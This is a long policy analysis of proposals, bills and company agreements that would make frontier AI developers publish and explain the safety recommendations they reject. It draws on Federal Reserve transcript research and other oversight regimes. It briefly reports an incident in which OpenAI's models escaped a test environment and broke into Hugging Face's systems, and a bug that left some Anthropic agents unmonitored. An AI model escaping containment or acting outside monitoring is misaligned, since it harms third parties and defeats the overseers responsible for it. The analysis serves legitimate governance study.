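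Section 3 of the bill would protect verifiers whose advice a developer ignores. The Under Secretary would normally have to revoke a verifier's licence if models it had verified failed to keep catastrophic risk at an acceptable level. The verifier could keep its licence by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended adequate corrective action, and that the failure happened because the developer did not take that action. Verifiers would therefore have good reason to put specific recommendations in writing, though they might also recommend more than they thought necessary. After an accident, investigators would have a record of what the verifier had advised and how the developer had responded, even if the public had never seen the response.

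The bill would do little for advisers inside a company. Only licensed verifiers could start the timetable, so a chief executive could reject the internal safety group's advice without telling the Under Secretary. Companies below the highest threshold would face only an annual compliance audit, on terms almost identical to Illinois's, and would have no duty to answer the auditor. The lower threshold is $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years.

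The bill would also bar states from adopting or enforcing new substantive obligations on AI developers concerning catastrophic-risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reports. That would make it very hard for a state to pass a comply-or-explain rule for safety recommendations, and Illinois would probably lose its audit requirement. Congress could create such a rule by adding to the existing timetable a requirement that the developer give reasons for any corrective action it would not take and publish its reply alongside the redacted report. A duty to publish reasons might face constitutional objections that a confidential reply would avoid.

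### The White House accord

A voluntary agreement will bring auditors into some of the same companies sooner. President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. In December, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

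The companies will therefore have to choose their auditors a month before those standards are due. None of the deadlines requires a company to publish its auditor's recommendations or explain why it refused one. The standards could add such a duty, since an internal control might include a record of each safety recommendation and who decided to decline it. However, a company could leave a voluntary agreement if it found the duty too burdensome.

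### What embedded evaluators may publish

Until a law settles what outside advisers may publish, that depends mainly on their agreements with developers. Anthropic and OpenAI announced new terms for embedded evaluators in late 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company cannot veto reports by the six METR staff who have employee-like access, but it can require narrow redactions. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. The public may therefore learn of a recommendation if METR makes it but not if another evaluator does.

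Even narrow redactions can remove a lot, as they did from METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic's research speed. A developer's explanation for declining advice would be hard to judge if the evidence behind the advice were missing.

OpenAI said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that its four embedded assessors can publish independently, but that it can redact confidential information and request delays. A delay could matter as much as a redaction, because advice to postpone a release is of little use to the public after the release.

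It is unclear how much narrower these terms are than OpenAI's earlier ones. In July and August 2026, METR and another research organisation, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating an incident in which OpenAI's models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Under the terms of that investigation, OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of its scope and terms, according to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*.

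Critics of OpenAI's programme have focused on access. In September, Sam Altman had promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said that the assessors' access was very narrow and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list approaches Apollo Research's assessors, they must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with that employee.

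OpenAI told NPR that there were no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time. It also said that assessors could ask to speak to other employees and that they had a process for getting company statements about things they had learned informally.

If the company approves in advance who embedded evaluators can talk to, the evaluators are less likely to find out how often management has overruled its internal safety staff. An employee whose recommendation management rejected may not want managers to know about the conversation.

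A right to publish a recommendation also does not oblige the company to answer it. In March 2026, METR tested some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own AI agents. It found a bug that left some subordinate agents' activity unmonitored, and Anthropic fixed it within 24 hours. But *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* points out that METR's public report described no formal process for escalating a problem that Anthropic declined to fix. That omission did no harm in this case because the fix was quick and uncontroversial, but it would matter more if an evaluator recommended a disruptive change, such as keeping a model out of internal use for a month.

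### A proposal to make developers explain

The explicit proposal closest to the sample clause comes from that same September 2026 paper, by Jacob Charnock and seven colleagues, most of them at GovAI. Embedded evaluators would publish a detailed report at least every quarter, including any recommendations that the developer had not yet addressed. The developer would publish a separate response giving its plan and timeline for the recommendations it adopted and its reasons for declining others, and would later publish updates on its progress.

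Charnock and colleagues are inconsistent about which refusals a developer should explain. In their discussion of public disclosure, they ask for an explanation only where the developer declines "key recommendations", but in their table of proposals they ask for reasons for declining any recommendation. Their executive summary does not mention reasons. OpenAI explained only the high-urgency recommendations it had declined for gpt-oss, which left most of its refusals unexplained. A developer that had to explain every refusal might spend time on minor ones, such as a decision not to reword a questionnaire. Charnock and colleagues do not specify who would decide which recommendations are key.

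The quarterly reports would partly solve the problem of missing explanations, which outsiders had to spot themselves under the British governance code. If a developer ignored a recommendation, it would soon appear on the evaluator's public list of unaddressed advice. Evaluators who stayed at the company continuously could also check whether it had kept its promises and whether the changes worked. The NTSB's staff do this kind of follow-up, but coroners cannot.

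The developer would have a narrow right to redact, and could not remove findings merely because they were unfavourable. The evaluator would keep editorial control and state whether any redaction was material to its conclusions. Readers would then know when a missing passage might change their view of the dispute.

A named senior employee responsible for safety would oversee the company's response. Serious or unresolved concerns would go to the board or another oversight body, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. A later version of the system could send exceptional cases to a government body. Unlike the sample clause, which relies on publication alone, this proposal would also put a disputed recommendation before people who could reverse the decision.

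Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may be less willing to host evaluators who publish detailed reports, which could expose vulnerabilities, commercial secrets or legal problems. A clause letting developers block publication would reassure them, but they could also use it to avoid defending a refusal. The proposal has no such clause, but for now it depends on developers agreeing to its terms.

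The proposal would also leave out much of the advice a developer receives. Its embedded assessments would cover at least the monitoring of AI agents inside the company, the security controls on those agents, and whether the company's models are aligned. Charnock and colleagues want assessments to extend further, but a recommendation about the filters on a public product might still be left out. Advice from internal safety staff would count only if an evaluator repeated it.

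*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by Miles Brundage and colleagues, argues that outside auditors with secure access to confidential information should verify developers' safety claims. It defines four levels of assurance, from time-limited audits of particular systems to continuous verification designed to withstand deception. An auditor with that access could check a developer's factual reason for declining a recommendation, such as a claim that existing filters already stop most misuse. The audit would not reveal a declined recommendation unless the developer had to disclose it or the auditor was free to report it.

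Cotra wants investigators to publish as much of their evidence as possible, and would rely more on outside scientists than on a single auditor. If the filter tests in the hypothetical case were public, independent experts could judge whether the model needed another month of work, and might reach a sound view without knowing that the company's safety group had asked for that month. The evidence would also help them assess the chief executive's reasons if a rule required the company to give any. But developers often regard the most informative evidence as commercially sensitive or dangerous to release.

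The table compares these arrangements as they stood in early December 2026.

| Rule, agreement or proposal | Who may recommend | What the public sees | Whether the developer must explain a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Act, audits from 2028 | Independent auditor, on compliance | Summary and redacted audit report | No |
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | No annual auditor | Safety frameworks and reports on new models | No known duty |
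| EU code of practice | Independent external evaluators | Summaries of some safety documents | No known duty |
| FRONTIER Act, a bill in committee | Licensed verifier | Summary and redacted report, without the developer's reply | No, but it must describe its actions to the verifier |
| White House accord | Outside auditors | Not specified in the deadlines | Not specified in the deadlines |
| Anthropic's terms for METR | Embedded METR staff | METR's reports, with narrow redactions | No duty announced |
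| OpenAI's terms for embedded assessors | Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce | Assessors' reports, subject to redaction and possible delay | No duty announced |
| Charnock and colleagues' proposal | Embedded evaluators | Quarterly reports and the developer's response | Yes, at least for key recommendations |

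## How disclosure changes what advisers say and what managers do

A law or contract may require a developer to publish the safety recommendations it rejects, but the effect on safety depends on how managers and advisers respond to the requirement. The case for the rule assumes that managers will weigh recommendations more carefully and that advisers will stay candid. These assumptions can conflict, because a manager who dislikes publishing rejections has a reason to discourage advisers from making recommendations that the developer might reject.

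### The manager's decision

Without disclosure, a manager who looks only at the company's interests follows a recommendation when B, the harm to the company that following it would avoid, is greater than K, the cost to the company of following it. B includes harms such as lawsuits, and K includes costs such as lost sales during a delay. A disclosure rule adds D, the cost to the company of a published refusal, which might come from bad press, wary customers or a regulator's questions. The manager now follows the recommendation when B + D is greater than K.

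The rule therefore changes the decision only when K lies between B and B + D. The change benefits society as a whole when B + E is greater than K, where E is the harm to other people that the recommendation would avoid.

Suppose that delaying a release by a month would cost a developer $5 million and reduce its own expected losses by $2 million. The delay would also reduce the chance of a $100 billion disaster by one in 10,000, which is worth $10 million to everyone else. Without disclosure, the manager refuses to delay, because the company would spend $5 million to save $2 million. If publishing the refusal would cost the company another $4 million, the manager accepts, because the delay would now save it $6 million. The rule has corrected the manager's neglect of harm to others, since the delay costs $5 million and brings total benefits of $12 million.

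Now suppose the adviser has misjudged the filters, and the delay would spare other people only $1 million of harm. The manager's own calculation doesn't change, so the company still delays the release. It spends $5 million to avoid $3 million of harm.

If D is no greater than E, the rule never makes this manager follow bad advice, but it may not make the manager follow all the good advice. In the first version of the example, a delay costing $8 million would still be worthwhile, but the manager would refuse it. If D is greater than E, the manager will follow some recommendations that cost more than they are worth. Ideally, a published refusal would cost the company exactly as much as the harm it left other people exposed to.

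D comes closer to that ideal when readers can judge explanations, because a company with a good reason for refusing then loses little by publishing it. If readers only count refusals, as British investors did when they treated a governance code as a checklist, a company loses about the same amount whatever its reason. Supporters of an AI rule could argue that catastrophes are so harmful that D may rarely exceed E for recommendations that would noticeably reduce the chance of one. But many recommendations would barely affect that chance.

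This calculation assumes that the manager already knows B and K. But having to publish reasons may lead a manager to investigate first, and the manager may then find that the company itself has more to lose than they thought. The manager can also avoid D without following the advice, by persuading the adviser to withdraw or reword it.

### The adviser's options

An adviser who wants to avoid a public dispute can soften a recommendation. "Delay the release until the new filters pass this test" might become "consider strengthening the filters", which management can follow with a minor change. The adviser can also raise the matter only in conversation, or say nothing about measures that management is likely to refuse. An adviser who fears blame after an accident may recommend every precaution they can think of.

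Suppose that before the rule, a safety group makes 20 formal recommendations in a year and management follows 10. After the rule takes effect, the group makes 12 formal recommendations and raises the other 8 informally. The table shows two possible outcomes.

| | Before the rule | After, if management follows two informal proposals | After, if management ignores informal proposals |
|---|---|---|---|
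| Formal recommendations | 20 | 12 | 12 |
| Formal recommendations followed | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| Formal acceptance rate | 50% | 75% | 75% |
| Informal proposals followed | none made | 2 of 8 | 0 of 8 |
| Safety measures adopted | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| Refusals the company publishes | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Refusals outsiders never see | 10 | 6 | 8 |

The acceptance rate rises from 50% to 75% in both versions, but the company adopts only one more measure than before if it follows some of the informal advice, and one fewer if it follows none. Outsiders would see nine acceptances and three refusals either way. They might be worse informed than these totals suggest, because the advice now given informally is probably the advice that management would most dislike refusing in public.

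Over-recommending can also raise the acceptance rate. If the group had kept its original 20 recommendations and added ten trivial ones that management followed, the rate would have risen to 67% without any important change in safety. A regulator who judged the rule by the acceptance rate could mistake timid or padded advice for success.

The rule could also make advisers bolder. A safety group has little reason to spend days writing a recommendation that management can ignore without consequence. If management has to explain a refusal, the recommendation gives the group some leverage, as the possibility of a ministerial direction does for British officials. Advisers may also prepare stronger evidence if outsiders might read it.

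### Why a concern for reputation can distort advice

Economists study such behaviour with models of "career concerns", in which experts care about how able they appear to be. *The wrong kind of transparency* (Prat 2002, published in the American Economic Review in 2005) distinguishes between showing outsiders what an expert did and showing them the consequences. Only the first can harm the people the expert works for, because it can lead the expert to disregard useful private information and act as outsiders would expect an able person to act.

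Suppose, for example, that nine in ten models are safe to release on schedule, and that outsiders think an adviser is equally likely to be able or mediocre. An able adviser always judges a model correctly, while a mediocre one is right 60% of the time. If both report honestly, the able adviser recommends delaying 10% of models and the mediocre one 42%, mostly by mistake. An outsider who sees only the recommendation should lower the probability that the adviser is able from 50% to about 19% if it is to delay, and raise it to about 61% if it is to release. Advisers who are unsure of their ability then have a reason to recommend release even when they see a warning sign.

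The incentive changes if outsiders later learn whether the model was dangerous. They would then see about a 63% chance that an adviser who had warned about a dangerous model was able. This fits Prat's finding that information about actions and information about consequences complement each other.

Outsiders will rarely be able to tell from the outcome whether safety advice was right. If a developer follows a recommendation, nobody sees what would have happened otherwise. If it rejects a warning about a one-in-10,000 risk of disaster, the release will almost always cause no disaster, so even a correct warning will look like a false alarm.

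Concern for reputation can also make advisers exaggerate. *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018) summarises a result by Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) that experts who do not know how good they are tend to conform to what people already believe. Those who know their ability well may instead overstate their private information to look confident. An AI safety researcher's warning could also impress other safety researchers, including future employers, even if the chief executive thinks it excessive.

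The same theory predicts a benefit, which economists call discipline. Experts have more reason to put effort into their work when outsiders can observe it more accurately. Disclosure could therefore produce advice that rests on better evidence but contains less disagreement, and the theory alone does not determine which effect is larger.

### The Federal Reserve's accidental experiment

The best evidence comes from the Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates. Its 19 members are the seven governors of the Federal Reserve Board and the presidents of the 12 regional reserve banks. All of them join the discussion, but only 12 can vote at a time. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that they then erased the tapes. In October 1993, under pressure from Congress, Chairman Alan Greenspan revealed that typed transcripts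 had survived in the archives. The Fed soon agreed to publish them with a five-year delay, and later extended this policy to future meetings.

Researchers can therefore compare what members said when they expected privacy with what they said once they expected publication. The change surprised most members, and the committee had not made it to improve its debates, so later changes in behaviour are easier to attribute to publication. Greenspan had warned Congress that publication would reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

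Even before 1993, members disagreed more in discussion than in their votes, which the Fed already published. In *The FOMC*, Meade (2005) coded the transcripts from 1989 to 1997, and later corrected the figures. Voting members voiced disagreement with Greenspan's interest rate proposal 11.8% of the time, but only 7.5% of official votes were dissents. Members without a vote disagreed 19.3% of the time. Meade suggests that a member might mention a small disagreement but see no need to dissent over it, or might want to support the chairman, who had to defend the decision in Congress. An AI safety group might have similar reasons to voice a concern without making it a formal recommendation.

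Meade and Stasavage (2008), in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, found that publication made members more reluctant to disagree with Greenspan aloud. Their 2004 working paper reported this effect for disagreement over both interest rates and the committee's stated leaning about future changes.

*Transparency and Pre-meetings* (Swank, Swank and Visser, 2006) uses Meade's data to compare 32 meetings before 1993 with 32 after. The figures cover voting members, who had about 320 opportunities to disagree in each period.

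| | 1989–1992 | 1994–1997 |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreements voiced in discussion | 48 | 27 |
| By governors | 17 | 5 |
| Dissenting votes | 35 | 13 |
| By governors | 16 | 2 |

Easier decisions do not seem to explain the fall in disagreement. The committee changed interest rates ten times in the later period and five times in the earlier one, and by several other measures its choices were at least as difficult. The publication of transcripts cannot be the whole explanation either, because dissenting votes were already public and fell even more steeply than voiced disagreements. Greenspan's growing authority may have contributed. Dissents by governors also stayed rare. According to Calomiris (2020), governors cast 208 of the 449 dissents from 1957 to 2013, but only four of the 76 from 1994 onwards.

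### Where the disagreement went

Swank and colleagues think part of the debate moved to private meetings. In their model, committee members want to look competent, and open disagreement suggests that some of them are wrong. When the public can read the formal discussion, members settle their differences privately first and then agree in public. If everyone attends the private meeting, outsiders learn no more than they did before disclosure. If some members are absent, the others may settle on a position without hearing what the absent members know.

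Greenspan had predicted such one-to-one discussions. Laurence Meyer, a governor from 1996 to 2002, described how Greenspan visited governors individually before committee meetings, and later used a board meeting the day before for the same purpose. Meyer called that board meeting "a much truer give-and-take" than the committee's formal session. The regional presidents did not attend it, and their disagreements fell less than the governors' did.

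This fits the theory, but Meyer joined the Fed after the change, so he could not compare the two periods firsthand. Greenspan might have held just as many private talks before 1993. Hansen and colleagues also found that their main results became stronger when they left out the governors, so private talks among governors do not explain all of the change in the formal meetings.

This is the closest evidence that advice at AI developers might become informal. The second column of the worked example would resemble the Fed if the chief executive and the head of the safety group agreed over lunch on what the group should formally recommend. Outside evaluators, like the regional presidents, would probably not be part of that conversation.

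### Discipline and conformity in the same meetings

Hansen and colleagues looked for both effects by using software to sort the words of the transcripts into 40 topics. Their main comparison covers 1989 to 1997 and the 19 members who were serving when the transcripts came to light. They reasoned that publication should affect newcomers more, because outsiders know less about newcomers' abilities and newcomers' careers depend more on the impression they make. So they compared the change in newcomers' behaviour with the change among colleagues who had 20 more years of experience at the Fed. This comparison removes the influence of events that affected everyone alike, such as a recession.

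In the first part of each meeting, members gave prepared views on the economy. After the change, newcomers' use of numbers rose relative to veterans' by 48% of the earlier average, and newcomers covered a wider range of topics. Both results suggest that newcomers prepared more thoroughly.

In the second part, members discussed interest rates after hearing Greenspan's proposal. Newcomers used more numbers but took less part in the debate. Relative to veterans, their statements fell by 34% of the earlier average and their questions by 52%. They kept to fewer topics, and the estimated probability that they would go along with Greenspan rose slightly, by 3.5%. Members at all levels of experience also spoke at greater length and interrupted each other less, although the Fed began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, which may have removed some short remarks.

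To compare the two effects, Hansen and colleagues measured how much each member's topics reappeared in what colleagues later said. Newcomers became more influential, including on Greenspan, whose topics at the following meeting were 2% to 12% closer to theirs, depending on the measure. The researchers conclude that discipline was at least as strong as conformity. They do not claim that monetary policy improved, since colleagues can take up a topic without making a better decision.

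*Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making* (Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello, 2026) uses 5,570 recommendations from 347 meetings between 1970 and 2008 to estimate whether publication improved the advice itself. Publication reduced disagreement with the chair by about ten percentage points among governors and four among presidents, but the paper estimates that it made members more likely to recommend the right policy overall. Members wanted to appear unbiased as well as competent, so those who habitually favoured high or low interest rates moderated their views.

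The benefit was uneven, as members made better recommendations in recessions but worse ones in booms, and presidents paid more attention to unemployment in their own regions. The estimates also depend on a model that infers the right policy from members' behaviour. Still, the study is a good reason not to treat every fall in disagreement as a loss. If a safety adviser habitually asked for more testing than the evidence supported, publicity might improve the adviser's recommendations by moderating them.

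The sample clause differs from the Fed's policy in ways that make self-censorship more likely at an AI developer. The Fed published everything after five years, whereas under the clause a developer would publish only refused recommendations, within 30 days. A Fed member could not avoid publication by agreeing with Greenspan, but a safety adviser could avoid it by recommending only what the chief executive already intended to do. Fed governors also have terms of up to 14 years, and Greenspan could not dismiss them.

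The benefit might also be smaller. Fed newcomers had to prepare for a discussion that the public would eventually read, whatever they said. But an adviser who expected management to accept a recommendation would not expect outsiders to read the evidence for it.

### Employees

Of all advisers, employees depend most on the managers their advice might embarrass, so they have the strongest reason to keep it informal. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of St Louis, said that regional bank presidents who were young and career-minded, with families to feed, were more moderate in opposing the Federal Reserve's governors. The governors approve the presidents' appointments but do not employ them, whereas members of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group owe both their jobs and their one-year places on the group to management.

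Under the sample clause, a chief executive who refused a recommendation would also have to sign a statement about a disagreement with their own staff. Colleagues might blame the safety group for the bad press. The group could avoid this by showing the chief executive a draft and then removing any recommendation the chief executive would refuse.

However, internal staff are also the advisers who would gain most from a rule, because management can currently reject their advice without outsiders noticing. An experienced researcher who could easily find another job might use the leverage a rule provides, while a junior one might prefer to mention a concern to a manager and let the manager decide whether to write it down.

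### Evaluators who depend on developers

Outside evaluators may depend on a developer for money or access, though not for promotion. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* also traced the evaluations in its sample to their funders. The same few outside organisations appeared repeatedly in different developers' evaluations, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The rest of the money came largely from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government funders, and this funding was more concentrated than chance would explain.

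An evaluator with few possible clients has a reason to avoid a reputation for causing trouble. If one developer had to publish an embarrassing refusal of its advice, others might choose a different evaluator or offer less access. But a developer also has few evaluators to choose from, and dropping a well-known one soon after a dispute would look suspicious. The mapping shows who depends on whom, but it did not test whether evaluators with developer funding give milder advice. It also covers only disclosed funding.

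Evaluators who are independent of developers can still have incentives to distort their advice. A philanthropic funder that worries about AI risk may favor evaluators who raise alarms, and a government may prefer those who study the risks it cares about. If most evaluators rely on the same few funders, their advice could be biased in the same direction, and agreement among them would be weaker evidence than it appears.

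### Licensed auditors and defensive advice

A licensed auditor may have more to fear from missing a danger than from annoying a client. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would protect the licence of a verifier that had recommended adequate fixes. The verifier would therefore benefit from recommending a costly precaution, while the developer would pay for it.

Suppose losing its licence would cost a verifier $20 million, and it sees a 1% chance that a particular weakness will lead to a failure and the loss of the licence. Recommending a fix is worth $200,000 to the verifier. If making the recommendation would cost it only $10,000 in staff time and goodwill, it will do so, even if the fix would cost the developer $5 million and prevent much less than $5 million in harm. A disclosure rule adds to the pressure on the developer, because it must either pay for the fix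 or publicly refuse a licensed verifier's advice.

If verifiers did this often, developers would publish many well-founded refusals and readers might stop paying attention. D would then be lower for important refusals as well as trivial ones. A developer could also tire of a demanding verifier and hire another, which would encourage verifiers to recommend less. No known study measures which pressure would be stronger, or how common defensive recommendations are among safety advisers generally. The Fed studies help little here, because committee members did not lose a licence for failing to recommend something.

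### Protecting candour without losing disclosure

The Bank of England tried to limit publicity to the part of a meeting that benefits from it. Members of its Monetary Policy Committee debated freely on the first day of their meeting and mostly read out prepared positions on the second. In 2014 Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, reviewed the Bank's practices in *Transparency and the Bank of England’s Monetary Policy Committee*. In remarks introducing the review, he supported publishing the second day's transcripts and the staff papers after five to ten years, while keeping "a safe space for genuine deliberation". In December 2014 the Bank agreed to an eight-year delay, according to the London School of Economics.

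Hansen and colleagues favour this arrangement because members do most of their preparation for the second day beforehand, so publication should encourage careful arguments without stifling a live debate. A developer could similarly keep its safety group's discussions private and apply the disclosure rule only to the final recommendation. The group would have to finish the recommendation before the chief executive saw it, or the two sides could negotiate the wording in private. A long delay before publication would help less, because the Fed's members changed their behaviour even though publication was five years away, and an explanation that appeared after eight years would be useless for deciding whether to trust a current model.

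A confidential log of informal and withdrawn advice would let an auditor count all 20 proposals in the worked example, not just the 12 formal ones. But people can keep a conversation out of a log. American open-government law restricts private meetings of whole committees, and although the Fed follows it closely without having to, Greenspan could still visit governors one at a time.

Better terms can make an evaluator less dependent on a developer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* proposes that the two sides agree on independence, access and legal protections before an assessment begins, so the developer cannot tighten the terms after an unwelcome finding. If the developer refuses a request for information, it should give the evaluator specific reasons, which would help the evaluator distinguish a real security concern from punishment for earlier advice. The developer could still offer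 worse terms for the next assessment, and the proposal would not protect the developer's own staff from losing influence.

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* calls for more transparency about funding and a wider range of funders. The FRONTIER Act would require regulations on verifiers' conflicts of interest, reports on their funding and audits of the independence of their staff and leaders. These measures would help readers decide how much to trust a recommendation. But a verifier would still have a reason to recommend too much, because it fears losing its licence, even if it took no money from the industry.

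A rule could discourage defensive advice by requiring advisers to rank their recommendations and estimate the benefits and costs of each. An adviser who marked everything as urgent would then look less credible. The estimates would often be rough, because nobody can measure a one-in-10,000 reduction in risk precisely, and developers usually know more than advisers about what a delay would cost. A developer could also attack a sound recommendation by disputing its figures. But a chief executive who thought an estimate was wrong could say so in the published explanation, and readers would have something specific to check.

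## What the cases share and what an AI rule would have to settle

Publishing a reason does little good unless somebody can check it and do something about a bad one. Existing regimes divide that work very differently.

| Regime | Who recommends | What triggers disclosure | Who must answer, and when | Who judges the answer | What follows a bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British governance code | Financial Reporting Council | A departure from the code | The company, in its annual report | Shareholders | Shareholder pressure |
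| German governance code | Government-appointed commission | A departure from the code | Both boards, every year | Shareholders, or a court if the declaration is false | Shareholder pressure, or annulment of a vote if the declaration is false |
| NTSB | The NTSB | Each recommendation to the Transportation Secretary | The Secretary, within 90 days | The NTSB | A public "unacceptable" status, and sometimes a new law |
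| Coroners' reports | The coroner | Each report | The recipient, within 56 days | No official body | The coroner may alert a regulator |
| Ministerial directions | The department's accounting officer | The official's formal objection | The minister, before the spending goes ahead | Parliament and its auditors | An inquiry and political criticism |
| Form 8-K | No one, though a director disagrees | The director's resignation over the disagreement | The company, within four business days | The director | The director's published letter |
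| Meta | The Oversight Board | Each recommendation | Meta, within 60 days | The Oversight Board | A low public grade |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss list | Three outside reviewers | OpenAI's own choice | OpenAI, at release | METR, for its own advice | Published criticism |
| Illinois Act, audits from 2028 | Independent auditor | The yearly audit | No one | No one | Nothing, unless the company also broke the Act |
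| FRONTIER Act, a bill | Licensed verifier | Each assessment | The developer, privately, within 14 days | The verifier | The Under Secretary of Commerce receives the verifier's opinion |

### Features that go with informative answers

Specific recommendations tend to get more specific answers. Meta explained how marking protected accounts might help attackers, and OpenAI explained why it wanted to keep a particular biology test, because each was replying to a specific proposal. Coroners, by contrast, describe a danger without prescribing a remedy, and many recipients reply by describing their existing policies in general terms.

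It also helps if the adviser can follow up after the reply. The FAA gave the NTSB the same answer to two different recommendations about air tours, and the public knows the answer was poor because the NTSB wrote a rebuttal. METR learned that OpenAI had unpublished thresholds for biological risk only by asking a second time. Timing also matters. A British minister must sign a direction before the money is spent, whereas Meta can meet its deadline by saying it is still considering the recommendation.

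These patterns come from a handful of cases and could easily mislead. Only eight of the ten regimes have a record, and the differences among them far outnumber the cases. The NTSB makes specific requests, keeps permanent staff, works to a legal deadline and has investigated the accident itself, so nobody can tell which of these leads to the better answers it receives. Meta and OpenAI volunteered to answer, which may mean they expected to look good. None of the regimes has a comparison group of similar organisations with no duty to reply.

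The Belfer Center study of AI evaluations compared evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. It concludes that formal mechanisms for access, response, remediation, verification and follow-up "could" make AI companies respond more consistently, and the evidence does not support a stronger claim.

### Who could judge an explanation

Company codes leave the judgment to shareholders, who in Britain can vote directors out. Public shareholders in Anthropic would have almost none of that power under the company's October 2026 filing for a stock market listing. A single share, held through a company belonging to the seven co-founders, carries 50.1% of the vote on almost everything (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). It is voted in line with the public vote only if most of the founders cannot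 agree on how to use it. The filing warns that ordinary shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter". Amazon and Google, which might have the expertise to assess a safety decision, hold a class of shares that normally has no votes.

Shareholders could still sell their shares, which would matter to a company that needs to raise money. But shareholders may gain from a risky launch if other people bear the harm. For example, the victims of a biological attack may own no shares in the company whose model the attacker used.

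**Boards** can read a recommendation in full and block a launch. At Anthropic, the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the directors. Its four sitting trustees are the head of a global health charity, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body, and reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule it. A board with such members would probably need its own technical adviser to judge a dispute about filters.

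Similar guardians have a poor record. According to Fortune (2026), which reported on a paper by Jesse Fried and Idan Reiter of Harvard Law School, three companies have ever given guardians of a mission the power to override investors. One ended in failure, another had already broken down once, and the third had just filed to go public. Three cases are too few to condemn the idea, but their record is a reason not to make the board the only judge.

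Regulators can also read what the public cannot, and they do not profit from the launch. They would need staff who know the company well. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* notes that in the United States, the nuclear regulator stations at least two inspectors at every power plant, and the main bank regulator keeps a permanent presence at institutions with more than $500 billion in assets. A regulator that only received documents could read confidential material but would otherwise be little better placed than the public to judge it.

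**Customers** can switch to another developer, and a large customer may employ people who understand the explanation. But a hospital choosing a model cares mainly about whether it meets the hospital's own needs. It has little reason to pay for better filters against weapons research, which protect other people. Governments are an exception because they buy models and are also responsible for public safety. Brundage and colleagues recommend writing audit requirements into public procurement, with the strictest requirements for uses such as health and defence.

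**Insurers** seem better placed, because a liability insurer pays when a company harms others, but only up to the policy's limit. In the earlier example, a month's delay that cut the chance of a disaster by one in 10,000 was worth $10 million to other people. The same delay would save an insurer with a $1 billion policy only $100,000, so the insurer would not press hard for it. Some policies may not cover the harm at all. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject insurers' requests to exclude AI risks, and to require developers that sell to the state to have explicit cover.

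**Evaluators** are the most likely to notice when a developer's technical reason for rejecting a recommendation is wrong. But they cannot order a company to do anything, and some depend on developers for money or access. An evaluator that grades the response to its own recommendation is also judging a dispute it is part of, as the NTSB does. This conflict of interest is tolerable if the grade has no automatic consequence.

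No one on this list has all four of expertise, access, independence and the power to act. The premise that outsiders can judge explanations therefore holds only for a few specialists with access to the evidence. Regulators, boards and the public can then act on what those specialists find. A rule that required developers to publish explanations without appointing such a specialist would depend on one coming forward, as METR did for gpt-oss.

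### Dangerous and secret information

If a developer fully explained why a model's filters are good enough, attackers might learn how to get around them. Even if it disclosed only that management had declined to strengthen the filters, attackers would know where to look for weaknesses.

Redaction deals with the first problem if the developer removes the method but leaves in the dispute. For example, "Users can defeat the biology filters by doing X" becomes "the safety group found a repeatable way to defeat the biology filters". The developer can file the rest confidentially. Under the arrangement that Brundage and colleagues propose for audits, the board, executives and in some cases regulators receive the whole report, while the public gets a summary or a redacted copy. A short delay would help with the second problem if it ends on a fixed date. If the delay lasted until the weakness was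 fixed, a developer could avoid admitting to the weakness by leaving it unfixed.

Commercial secrets are harder to handle because the secret may be the company's reason for rejecting a recommendation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that developers could redact information that is security-sensitive, commercially sensitive, legally privileged or confidential to a third party, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. If a company rejected a recommended one-month delay because a rival was about to launch, it could call that reason commercially sensitive and leave it out of its published explanation. A rule should let the company withhold details, such as the rival's name, but require it to disclose that competition was the reason.

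These measures have a price. The regulator would accumulate a file of unfixed weaknesses at several companies, which would itself be worth stealing.

### Refusals as evidence in court

A signed refusal would help anyone who later sued the developer. If a model contributed to an accident, the plaintiff could show a jury that the developer's own safety group had recommended waiting another month. Company lawyers might discourage staff from writing recommendations down. They might also have the safety group address its advice to the legal department so that the company could try to claim attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communications made to obtain legal advice.

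The rule would add less legal risk than this suggests, because American plaintiffs can already demand relevant internal documents. They would mainly learn which ones to ask for. A careful explanation written when the company rejected a recommendation can also help its defense, since a negligence case depends largely on whether the company acted reasonably given what it knew.

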